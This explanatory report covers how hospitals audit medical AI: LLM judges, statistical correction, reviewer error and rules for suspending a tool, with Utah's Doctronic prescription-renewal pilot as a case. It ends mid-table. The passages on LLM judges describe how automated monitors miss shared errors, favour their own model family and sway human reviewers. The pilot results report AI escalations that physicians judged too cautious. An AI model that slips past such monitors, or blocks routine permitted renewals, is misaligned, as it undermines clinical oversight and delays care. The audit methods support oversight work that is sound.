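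If 5% of a medical AI's outputs are wrong, an automated judge that marks every output as correct will agree with specialists 95% of the time without detecting any errors. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which judges agreed with human annotators on 68% to 99% of ratings of medical answers. Without knowing what share of the answers were wrong, we can't tell from these figures whether a judge would save specialist time.

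A later version of the method, PPI++, weights the judge's scores by how well they predict the specialists' verdicts. The judge has no effect at a weight of zero, and the method is the same as the plain version at a weight of one. The table shows how many specialist reviews would be needed without the judge to match the precision that each version gets from 200, assuming PPI++ uses the best weight.

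| Judge | Disagreement with specialists | Plain version | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 2% | about 450 | about 510 |
| Weaker judge | 6% | about 156 | about 230 |
| As accurate as RadCoT in the simulation | 9.8% | about 100 | about 246 |
| Marks everything as correct | 5% | 200 | 200 |

The weighted version is safer, but auditors have to estimate the weight from the same 200 reviews, so the real gain is a little smaller. A judge with RadCoT's accuracy would add the equivalent of fewer than 50 reviews.

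*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary methods when specialists have labelled very few items. The paper's software requires at least 15 labelled items, which is far too few for rare errors, since 15 outputs with a 5% error rate contain fewer than one error on average. With the good judge, even 200 reviews would contain only about four disagreements. If there happened to be none, the formula would give a margin of error of about 0.4 points, but by the rule of three the judge could still be wrong on up to 1.5% of outputs.

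### Blind spots, updates and influence on reviewers

With all these methods, the software may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks, as with the 138 scans that six models all got wrong. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that a judge may favour outputs from its own family of models and reinforce the errors they share. Croxford and colleagues tested for this favouritism and found none, and one judge scored its own model's summaries more harshly than a rival judge did.

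Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but different models can still make the same mistake on a difficult scan. If specialists read only the outputs that the judge flags as doubtful, they will never see these shared mistakes. In prediction-powered inference, specialists read a random sample, and any shared mistake in it appears as a disagreement between the specialist and the judge. Shared mistakes therefore make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided the specialists recognise them.

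A vendor's update may also change the judge. If an update made the judge in the worked example mark 8% of notes as wrong instead of 6%, the old correction of −1% would raise the estimated error rate from 5% to 7%, even though the notes were no worse. A hospital can avoid this by running a fixed version of the judge on its own computers. It can also have the new version score the 200 notes that specialists have already reviewed, then recalculate the correction without more specialist time.

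That repeat test is also much more sensitive than waiting for new reviews. If an update raised disagreement from 2% to 10%, the stored notes would show about 20 disagreements instead of 4. The 17 new reviews in an average month would show only one or two disagreements.

Stored reviews are less useful if the AI under audit has also changed. Moving a judge to a new setting causes similar problems. Fox and colleagues found that none of the score thresholds they had set on their test notes worked on notes from commercial scribes. The MedJUDGE review also suggests reversing the order of the answers or reformatting the scoring scale to see whether the scores change, a check that needs no specialists.

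A third concern is that specialists who see the judge's score may go along with it. If they did so in half of the disagreements in the worked example, the estimate would move from 5% to 5.5%, towards the judge's 6%, and the margin of error would shrink because fewer disagreements remained. The audit would then look more precise even though it had become less accurate. Auditors should therefore hide the scores until the specialist has recorded a verdict, as Chen and colleagues did.

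Hiding the judge's scores permanently would waste information, because the judge is sometimes right. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), people re-examined their disagreements with a judge of clinical notes. They corrected their own labels where the judge was right and improved its instructions where it was wrong. A hospital can do the same after specialists record their blind verdicts, but it should keep the original verdicts, since rechecking only the disagreements biases the result.

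### How many reviews a judge needs

In the example, the 200 random reviews used for the audit also calibrate the judge, so calibration takes no extra specialist time. The reviews take about 17 hours at five minutes each, or 33 hours at ten.

Developing the judge takes extra reviews, because auditors can't test it fairly on the cases they used to adjust its instructions. It will do better on those than on new ones. Croxford and colleagues used 160 of their 200 physician-scored summaries for development and kept 40 for testing. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes calibrating a small judge with 93 physician-scored responses. The responses came from only two cases, so a hospital with more varied outputs would probably need more scored responses.

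A department might therefore plan 100 reviews for development and 200 for the first year's audit. At five minutes each, these would use up a 25-hour budget. Without a judge, the department could spend the same hours on 300 ordinary audit reviews. With a good judge, the 200 audit reviews would be worth about 450 ordinary reviews. With a judge as accurate as RadCoT, they would be worth only about 246, and the department would do better to spend all its hours on ordinary reviews.

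From the second year, all 300 reviews can go to the audit if the judge needs no further development. They would be equivalent to about 665 reviews without a judge if the judge is good, or about 370 if it is less accurate and auditors use the weighted version. The department won't know at the outset which kind of judge it has. Four disagreements in 200 reviews are compatible with a true disagreement rate of 0.5% to 5%, and a judge in that range could be very useful or useless.

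## Running the reviews so that the judgments can be relied on

Specialists make mistakes, get tired and disagree about what counts as an error, but most of the calculations so far treat their verdicts as correct. In an audit of a few hundred cases, a handful of wrong verdicts can change the result.

### A review session, step by step

The times below are rough planning figures, in line with the three hours of set-up and ten minutes per disagreement used earlier for the review budget.

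| Step | Specialist time | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the questions and error grades | About 2 hours, once | Reviewers apply different standards |
| Hide the AI's answer | Up to an hour to test the screen, then none | Reviewers lean towards the AI's answer |
| Show the material the AI had | Up to 1 minute per case | Reviewers and AI answer different questions |
| Record the verdict | A few seconds per case | Reviewers can revise it after seeing the AI's answer |
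| Adjudicate disagreements | About 10 minutes each | Reviewers' mistakes count as AI errors |

**Questions and grades.** Reviewers agree more often when they have fewer grades to choose from. Two physicians scored 80 AI outputs for *MedEvoEval* (2026). They agreed on whether the diagnosis was acceptable for 91% of the outputs, but chose the same grade from five options for only 71%.

Reviewers also need a rule for incomplete answers. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two clinicians scored the same 100 AI answers about patient records, which included extra borderline cases. They disagreed on 14, mostly partial answers, and the same clinician was more lenient in 13 of them. The AI's measured error rate on this sample would therefore differ by at least 12 percentage points depending on which clinician did the audit.

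Worked examples help set a common standard. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of an AI safety net at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Three physicians agreed on an example of every grade, and the 108 physicians who rated patient visits received these examples, video training and regular office hours for questions.

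**Hiding the AI's answer.** Reviewers who see the AI's answer may go along with its mistakes. If they did so for a third of the mistakes, an error rate of 5% would look like 3.3%. Hiding the answer is easy when the AI classifies a scan or a report. A reviewer of an AI-drafted note has to see the note, but the department can still hide the software version, any automated score and whether the treating clinician accepted the draft.

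To judge the AI fairly, a reviewer needs the same material it had. A reviewer who sees a later CT scan may blame the AI for missing something that was invisible on the X-ray. One who lacks the earlier scans that the AI had may excuse a miss that those scans should have helped it avoid. The department can have the reviewer record a verdict on the original material, then open the later results and record whether the AI turned out to be right.

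**Recording the verdict.** The software should lock each verdict before it reveals anything else, and log the time taken. It should also let reviewers say they don't know. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, some of these abstentions would have been guesses.

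**Adjudication.** A senior specialist can settle disagreements alone, or the reviewers can discuss them. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of radiologists resolved many disagreements about chest X-rays within two rounds of discussion. But the majority votes of two separate panels still often differed, and discussion did not improve agreement on every finding.

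An adjudicator who receives only disputed cases knows that somebody got each one wrong. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* avoided this by mixing in a similar number of undisputed images, so the graders could not tell which were disputed. This roughly doubles the reading but keeps the adjudicator's judgment independent.

The method of adjudication can also change the result. *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* compares diagnoses made on a screen with diagnoses made under a microscope. When adjudicators compared the two readings directly, the disagreement rate was 4.8%, much lower than with the study's original method. A department that changes its adjudication method halfway through the year may therefore mistake the effect of the new method for a change in the AI.

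### The registry's one-minute limit

The British Columbia registry's experts had little time and were not technical, so Gondara and colleagues kept the review sessions simple. The screen offered two choices, reportable or non-reportable, and the experts had one minute per report.

Hiding the software's earlier answers from the experts worked better for the language model than for the older eMaRC program. The sample contained only reports that eMaRC had marked as reportable, so experts who knew this also knew eMaRC's answer for every report.

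The time limit made the workload predictable. The limit probably suits short reports with an obvious answer, but an expert who runs out of time on a long one has to guess. Gondara and colleagues don't say how often this happened. The 98% accuracy they assumed for the experts may not hold under the limit.

A third button, "needs longer", would address this with a modest increase in reviewing time. If 5% of the reports took four minutes instead of one, the audit would take about 29 hours instead of 25. The registry could also use the number of reports in this group to judge whether one minute was generally enough.

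### How reviewer error distorts a small audit

When reviewers answer a yes-or-no question, the AI appears to be wrong whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

apparent error rate = a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)

where a is the AI's true error rate and r is the reviewer's. If both are 2%, the apparent rate is 3.9%, and half of the apparent errors are the reviewer's. If time pressure raised the reviewer's error rate to 5%, the same AI would appear to be wrong 6.8% of the time.

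Expert errors also affect the monthly alarms described in the section on scheduling. An alarm set at six errors in 126 reports goes off in 4.2% of months if the model's error rate is 2% and the experts are always right. If the experts also misjudge 2% of reports, it goes off in 37% of months, although the model has not changed.

A second expert can prevent most of these false alarms by rereading the apparent errors. There would be about five a month, and rereading them with five undisputed reports mixed in would take ten minutes at the registry's pace. Rereading can't reveal reports that the model and the first expert both got wrong. These would be only 0.04% of the total if the two made mistakes independently, but more if both struggle with the same reports.

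Reviewer error distorts estimates of sensitivity even more when the condition is rare. In the invented example from the first section, 50 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax and the AI catches 90% of them. Suppose the radiologist errs on 2% of films. They would miss one pneumothorax and wrongly report one on 19 of the 950 other films, giving 68 apparent cases. The AI would have flagged only about 45 of these, because it correctly cleared most of the 19, so its sensitivity would appear to be 66%. Rereading the 23 films that the AI seemed to have missed would take under half an hour and correct most of the error.

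Auditors who know the reviewers' error rate can correct the overall figure with

true error rate = (apparent error rate − r) / (1 − 2r)

but the result depends heavily on r. If r could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, an apparent rate of 3.9% is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 3%, even before allowing for chance.

### More cases or more readers

At five minutes per review, a 25-hour budget covers 300 cases read once or 100 cases read three times. Assuming the AI's true error rate is 5%, the table shows the error rate reviewers would find on average under each plan, with its margin of error. For cases read three times, the majority verdict counts.

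| Each reviewer's error rate | 300 cases read once | 100 cases read three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% ± 2.7 points | 5.0% ± 4.3 points |
| 2% | 6.8% ± 2.8 points | 5.1% ± 4.3 points |
| 5% | 9.5% ± 3.3 points | 5.7% ± 4.5 points |
| 10% | 14.0% ± 3.9 points | 7.5% ± 5.2 points |

If reviewers are wrong on about 1% of cases, having each case read once is better than taking a majority vote on fewer cases. At 2% the two plans are roughly equal, and at 5% or more the errors in single readings outweigh the benefit of reviewing more cases. The majority vote helps only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

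However, if a hospital only wants to know which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate, it is best to have specialists read more cases once each rather than fewer cases several times. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove this for large enough budgets, and a numerical search of nearly five billion combinations gave the same result for smaller ones.

Reviewers' mistakes affect both tools. If a reviewer is right with probability q, a true difference of ε between the tools appears as (2q − 1)ε. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, a difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.6. Three readers per case would bring it back to 1.9, an improvement of 18%. Using the same number of readings to cover three times as many cases, with one reader each, reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which helps much more.

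Dorner and Hardt make an exception for audits where the exact error rate matters more than the ranking, as it does in most hospital audits. Their result also assumes that extra cases are easy to obtain and that reviewers' mistakes don't systematically favour the worse tool.

The right number of readers also depends on whether the question has one correct answer. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report simulations based on subjective ratings, such as whether a comment is offensive. More cases were generally better for checking a model against the majority view, but capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per case. Few hospitals could have that many specialists review each case, so they should avoid audit questions that are largely a matter of taste.

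### What agreement statistics show

A department can't tell which row of that table applies to it without measuring how often its reviewers disagree. Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers agree on 92 of 100 outputs. If each marks half of the outputs as wrong, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each marks only four as wrong, and never the same ones, chance agreement is 92.3% and kappa is −0.04. The same problem arose when two clinicians checked an AI's labels on 80 health questions for *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026). Agreement was high, but kappa was close to zero.

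| What the physicians judged | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnoses in simulated cases (*MedEvoEval*) | 91% | 0.82 |
| AI answers to exam questions (Philipp and colleagues) | 84% | 0.61 |
| AI answers about patient records (*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*) | 86% | 0.56 |
| Errors in clinic visits, some with AI support (Korom and colleagues) | Not reported | 0.22–0.29 |
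| AI labels on health questions (*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*) | 92–95% | 0.00–0.18 |

An audit report should therefore give the counts as well as kappa. The most useful count is the number of outputs that both reviewers marked as wrong, out of all those that at least one of them did. In the example with four errors each, this is zero out of eight, even though the reviewers agreed on 92% of outputs.

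Percentage agreement also gives a rough estimate of the reviewers' own error rate. If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rate r, they disagree on 2r(1 − r) of cases. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study disagreed on 16% of answers, which corresponds to an error rate of about 9% each. With reviewers like these, an AI that is wrong 2% of the time would appear to be wrong about 10% of the time. Some of the disagreement may have come from different standards rather than mistakes, but single readings would be just as unreliable.

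### Reading only some cases twice

Most departments can measure disagreement between reviewers by having a second reviewer read only some of the cases. Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate 1,387 of 5,666 visits, about a quarter, and one physician rate each of the others. The low kappas showed that even trained physicians often disagreed about whether a clinician had made an error. The comparison of clinicians with and without AI support was still useful, because the raters didn't know which group a visit belonged to, so their disagreements affected both groups. The same ratings would be much less reliable as a measure of how many errors the clinicians made. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

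With 300 reviews, a department could read 240 cases, 60 of them twice. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers make few mistakes, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 for 300 cases read once and 4.3 for 100 cases read three times. The 60 cases should be chosen at random, because reading only the difficult ones twice would exaggerate the disagreement. If reviewers disagree on 9 of the 60, the true disagreement rate is probably between 8% and 26%, which is imprecise but enough to show that single readings are not reliable.

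The department can then clarify the questions or have a third specialist settle disagreements. Philipp and colleagues settled disagreements this way among 18,000 of their answers. After two readings, 2,770 (15%) had no majority verdict, and another physician's reading resolved 92% of those. At a 15% disagreement rate, having a third specialist read only the disputed cases takes an average of 2.15 readings per case instead of three.

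If the reviewers agree well, the department can have fewer cases read twice. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing language models outside medicine, allows one of its double-rated samples to shrink from 15% to 10% of items once the raters agree well enough. It also sets the budget for human raters first and cuts the samples to fit, which is sensible for hospitals too.

### Cases without a consensus

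The published Aravind results cover only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which is a demanding standard. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 25% of 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging AI had three or more graders per image, and 17% had one.

Excluding images on which graders disagree gives a cleaner reference standard, because one ophthalmologist's mistake is less likely to count as an error by the AI. But graders tend to disagree about difficult images, which are probably harder for the AI too, so excluding them can make the AI look better than it is in the clinic.

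The exam questions show both effects. Philipp and colleagues' physicians reached no verdict on 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the easiest questions, compared with 7.5% for the hardest. Of the resolved answers, 76% were right in the easiest group and 47% in the hardest.

In a more extreme example from *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, called 22 scenarios a tie, mostly because they were outside gastroenterology. In the other 19, where the gastroenterologist had a clear preference, agreement was much higher, and all three physicians favoured the researchers' own system far more often.

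For Aravind, the size of the effect depends on how many severe cases the rule removed. The program recognised 142 of the 146 severe cases that remained, or 97%. If the rule removed ten other severe cases and the program missed half of them, its sensitivity with those cases included would be 94%. Brant and colleagues don't estimate sensitivity with the disputed photographs included.

A hospital can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the AI's accuracy twice, first counting it as wrong on every disputed case and then as right on every one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct on 66.0% of the 3,720 answers with a verdict. Including the 80 without one gives a range of 64.6% to 66.7%, so dropping them made little difference. If a tenth of cases had no consensus, the range would be 10 points wide, and the hospital would need a biopsy, a repeat scan or another specialist to narrow it.

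### A blinded peer review of radiograph reports

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) used a blinded review even though reviewers had to read the text they were auditing. Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois, had built a model that drafts X-ray reports for radiologists to edit and sign. Peer reviewers compared 400 reports written with the model with 400 that the same radiologists had written before they started using it. Half the reports in each group were for chest X-rays.

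The team drew the reports at random, with equal numbers from each radiologist, so the busiest radiologists did not dominate the sample. Reviewers did not know who had written a report or whether its writer had used the model, and nobody reviewed their own work. They rated clinical accuracy on four levels, from disagreeing with most of the report to finding everything correct. A finding counted as critical if getting it wrong would change the patient's immediate care.

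The reviewers found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41) or in the quality of the text (p = 0.06). They were unanimous about clinical accuracy for 61% of reports. The team also counted corrections that radiologists had added to signed reports, and found 17 in 11,980 reports written with the model and 16 in the same number written without it. This count takes no specialist time, but it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

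A power analysis guided the sample size, but the main article doesn't state the smallest difference it was designed to detect. By a simple calculation, if 10% of the earlier reports had a fault, comparing 400 of them with 400 later ones would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. For chest X-rays alone, the rate would have to reach about 20%. The study's statistical model used all four levels, so it may have been somewhat more sensitive. Even so, the result is stronger evidence against a large decline in quality than against a small one.

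The reviewers also judged reports that a radiologist had already corrected, whereas the registry's audit compared the model's own answers with the experts'. To find out how often the drafts are wrong, a hospital would have to review them before the radiologist edits them. But the design is good for finding out whether patients' reports have become worse since the hospital started using the AI.

### Fatigue, time pressure and rare errors

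There is little direct evidence on how fatigue affects specialists who audit AI. The closest comes from *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders*, in which people judged whether retinal photographs were clear enough to use. They typically took two to four seconds per image, and they were a quarter faster on the last 50 images than on the first 50. Timings alone can't show whether they had become more skilled, more careless or both.

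A department can reduce the effects of reviewer fatigue with little effort by keeping sessions short and shuffling the cases. The registry's monthly portion takes two hours, which an expert could split into four half-hour sessions. If reviewers always read one hospital's scans last, the effects of their tiredness could be mistaken for a fault at that hospital.

When errors are rare, reviewers may also miss a larger share of them, as people searching images for rare targets do in laboratory experiments. Specialists may do better because they know what they are looking for, but a reviewer who has just passed 80 correct notes could easily overlook a missing allergy in the 81st. The registry's experts were less exposed to this problem because about 30% of the reports they read were non-reportable, so both answers came up often.

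### Checks that reveal a failing audit

A department can test its reviewers during the audit. The times below assume 300 reviews a year at five minutes each.

| Check | Specialist time per year | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 planted cases with known errors | 1 hour 40 minutes | Reviewers pass several of them |
| 24 repeat readings by the same reviewer | 2 hours | The reviewer often gives a different verdict |
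| Log of review times | None | Many reviews are much faster than in the pilot |
| Comparison of reviewers' error counts | None | One reviewer finds far fewer errors than the others |

Planted errors can come from earlier audits, or staff can make them by deleting a fact from a correct note. If reviewers can't see the AI's answer, as in the registry, the planted cases should be difficult ones whose correct answer is known from a biopsy or follow-up. Reviewers should know that the audit includes planted cases but not which ones, and auditors must leave these cases out of the AI's error rate.

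Suppose reviewers catch 14 of the 20 planted errors, or 70%, and find errors in 3% of the real notes. The true error rate is then probably closer to 4.3%. With only 20 planted cases, the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so the true error rate could be from 3.5% to 6.3%. Even if reviewers caught all 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such errors.

For repeat readings, the same specialist should review the case again after several weeks, without seeing the earlier verdict. This reveals inconsistency but not a consistent misunderstanding, because a reviewer who always accepts notes without a medication list will accept them both times. A second reader is more likely to catch that mistake.

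Each task needs its own threshold for review time. Three seconds may be enough to judge whether a photograph is blurred but not to compare a note with a ten-minute consultation. The department can compare how many errors reviewers find only if it assigns cases at random, since otherwise one reviewer may have had easier cases. If colleagues find errors in 5% of outputs, a reviewer who reads 100 and finds none either is missing errors or happened to get 100 outputs without any, which has a chance of about 0.6%.

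When a reviewer fails a check, another specialist should reread a random sample of that reviewer's cases before anyone uses the results. Rereading thirty cases takes two and a half hours, which could come from the time the department has reserved for unplanned checks.

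## Deciding when to review more, review less or stop the system

Suppose the reviewers find eight errors when the department expected three. The month may have been unusual, or the reviewers may have been too strict. If the department decided beforehand how it would respond to eight errors, it can act without debating these explanations while patients are still receiving the tool's outputs. Setting the rule beforehand also lets the department calculate how often it would cause a false alarm.

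The rules should state which results lead to more review or to suspension, who decides, and how quickly. They should name a person who can switch the tool off, with a deputy for holidays, and describe how staff will do the work without it. They should also list the events that restart intensive review even if the latest audit was good.

### When a rise is large enough to act on

The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a disagreement rate rising from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles. Whether this is a real change depends on the number of cases.

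| | 100 cases per audit | 300 cases per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in the two audits | 3, then 8 | 9, then 24 |
| Rise, with 95% confidence interval | 5 points (−1.3 to 11.3) | 5 points (1.4 to 8.6) |
| p-value (Fisher's exact test) | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a significant result if the true rates are 3% and 8% | About 23% | About 70% |

Chance could easily explain the rise if each audit covered 100 cases, but probably not if each covered 300. A department that audits 100 cases at a time and waits for statistical significance would miss a real rise of this size about three times in four.

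The smaller audit does badly partly because the earlier 3% is itself uncertain. If several years of audits have already established a rate of 3%, the department can compare the new result with that rate rather than with a single earlier audit. Eight or more disagreements in 100 cases would then occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A long record makes each new audit more informative without taking more specialist time, as long as the tool and the audit method have stayed the same.

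The table below turns this into a rule for a hypothetical department that reviews 100 cases a quarter and has an established disagreement rate of 3%. The last three columns give the chance of each result at different true disagreement rates.

| Disagreements | Action | Who decides, and when | True rate 3% | True rate 8% | True rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | Continue as before | Nobody needs to | 97% | 30% | 0.5% |
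| 7 to 9 | Review another 100 random cases | Audit lead, within two weeks | 3% | 42% | 5% |
| 10 or more | Suspend the tool and investigate | Clinical director, within a day | 0.1% | 28% | 94% |

If the second hundred cases also contain seven or more disagreements, the department suspends the tool. If the tool's disagreement rate had risen to 8%, the whole rule would suspend it in 57% of quarters, compared with about 1 quarter in 500 if the rate were still 3%. Reviewing the second hundred cases at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, which the nine-hour reserve in the earlier budget would cover.

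Serious errors need a separate rule, because one renewal that could have killed a patient is reason enough to act. The department should look for similar outputs straight away, for example every renewal of the same drug for patients with kidney disease. The results of that search don't count towards the error rate.

Suspending a system also has a drawback, because people then have to do its work. When the British Columbia registry's first model failed its audit, the experts could keep reading every report while the team rebuilt the model. A hospital that has reassigned the staff who used to do the work may not have that option. It can often suspend the system for only part of the work instead, such as one scanner's images or one group of drugs.

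### Events that restart intensive review

A software update, a new scanner or a new patient group can make earlier audits a poor guide to current performance. The department can limit the extra reviews to the affected outputs. If one site buys a scanner, specialists could review the AI's first 50 results from that machine and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. This would detect an error rate of 15% about 95% of the time. If the rate were still 2%, the check would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

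A hospital should be more cautious when it starts using a tool for a new patient group. If it extends an adult tool to teenagers, it has no local results for them. For these patients, it should treat the tool as newly installed and hide its outputs from clinicians until specialists have reviewed a first sample. A software update affects every patient, so review restarts for the whole tool.

### Tightening and relaxing inspection in factories

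Manufacturers have used written rules of this kind since the middle of the twentieth century. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the number of defects is within a limit. The international standard ISO 2859-1, which descends from the American military standard MIL-STD-105, has three levels of inspection and rules for moving between them.

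| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | A long run of good lots (ten in the older American standard), steady production and approval by the responsible authority |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Inspection stops until the supplier fixes the problem | Five lots fail under tightened inspection |

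Tightened inspection often takes no more time than normal inspection. For lots of 501 to 1,200 items and an acceptable defect rate of 2.5%, the inspector normally checks 80 items and accepts the lot if it has up to five defects in the sample. Under tightened inspection, the inspector still checks 80 items but allows only three defects. If 6% of the items are defective, a lot has a 65% chance of passing normal inspection and a 29% chance of passing tightened inspection. If 2.5% are defective, the chances are 98% and 86%. Tightening therefore causes more false alarms, which makes sense once a supplier has given cause for doubt. Reduced inspection saves time because the inspector checks only 32 items.

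A hospital could treat each month's outputs as a lot. The most useful rule to copy is that reduced inspection begins only after a long run of good lots and ends after one bad lot. The requirement for steady production also applies, because a frequently updated tool never builds up a long record on one version.

However, the factory rules are too slow for stopping a medical tool, so a hospital needs a faster rule for suspension, such as the limit of ten disagreements above. A factory can hold back a bad lot, but clinicians have usually acted on a month's outputs before auditors score them. With monthly lots, a tool would spend at least five months under tightened inspection before inspection stopped.

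### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah has tried a schedule of decreasing review for an AI system that, in the later phases, renews existing prescriptions without a doctor's signature. The system, built by the health technology company Doctronic, covers about 190 drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label, and the system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances.

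The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. It sets out three phases:

- **Phase one.** For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every AI decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
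- **Phase two.** For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three.** Physicians review 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

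Doctronic's signed agreement lists what the company must measure before it can advance, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate and cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. Either side may end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

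The state could easily have set a pass mark, such as requiring that physicians disagree with no more than 18 of the first 250 recommended renewals. A system with a true disagreement rate of 5% would then fail about one time in 20, and one with a rate of 10% would pass about one time in 12.

### Patients or prescriptions

Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether the 250 refers to patients or renewals. The signed agreement specifies patients, both in its description of the approval process and in its outline of the phases. *JAMA Health Forum*'s commentary also refers to 250 patients, according to Stanford's summary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

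The difference comes from a change in the rules. Each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ. Dinsmore's description matches this newer rule. The FAQ describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't match the contract's wording. Legion Health's separate pilot adds to the confusion because its first phase covers 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

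The newer rule is much stricter because it requires 250 reviews for each medication group, not 250 in total. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, from eye drops to anticoagulants. If 250 reviews were spread evenly over nine classes, each would get about 28, and a class in which reviewers found no errors could still have an error rate of up to 10%. With 250 reviews in each class, that limit falls to 1.2%. If the state's medication groups match these classes, the first phase needs at least 2,250 reviews. At five minutes each, they would take about 188 hours, compared with 21 hours for 250 reviews.

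Counting prescriptions instead of patients can count the same person several times. A patient with a 30-day renewal can return every month, so 250 prescriptions in a group could come from only 84 people who each renewed about three times. Repeat renewals are probably easier to judge correctly than first ones, so they provide less evidence about new patients. The state could also require a minimum number of different patients in each group.

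### The first five months of results

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. For the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, the first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so some reports give the agreement rate as 91% and others as 97%.

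TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the results only as percentages. The table shows them as counts out of a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
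| Physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Physician considered it too cautious | 87 |

Without the number of cases, readers can't tell how precise these figures are. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% would be about 84% to 95% if it came from 100 recommendations, and about 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000.

The 91% is the better figure for deciding whether the system may advance, because a second opinion on only the disputed cases can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. With the pass mark of 18 disagreements in 250, a system with 91% agreement would fail about four times in five, while one with 97% would almost always pass. The written rule should therefore define agreement as well as state the pass mark.

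The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but gives no figures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies' public reports to compare AI–human disagreement with a human–human baseline, and to give the date of each phase change and the results that justified it.

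Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could notice that a laboratory result was missing, but not that a patient had forgotten to mention a new diagnosis. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could check for such omissions by comparing a sample of renewals with patients' full medical records.

About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring, but in phase one a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the patient, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone.

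### What each phase can show

The calculations below use the original schedule and assume one review per patient, five minutes per review and 50 reviews a month in phase three. Fifty reviews would cover 5% of renewals if there were 1,000 a month, or 10% if there were 500.

| Phase | Reviews | Highest serious-error rate still possible if reviewers find none | Physician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 250 | 1.2% | 21 hours |
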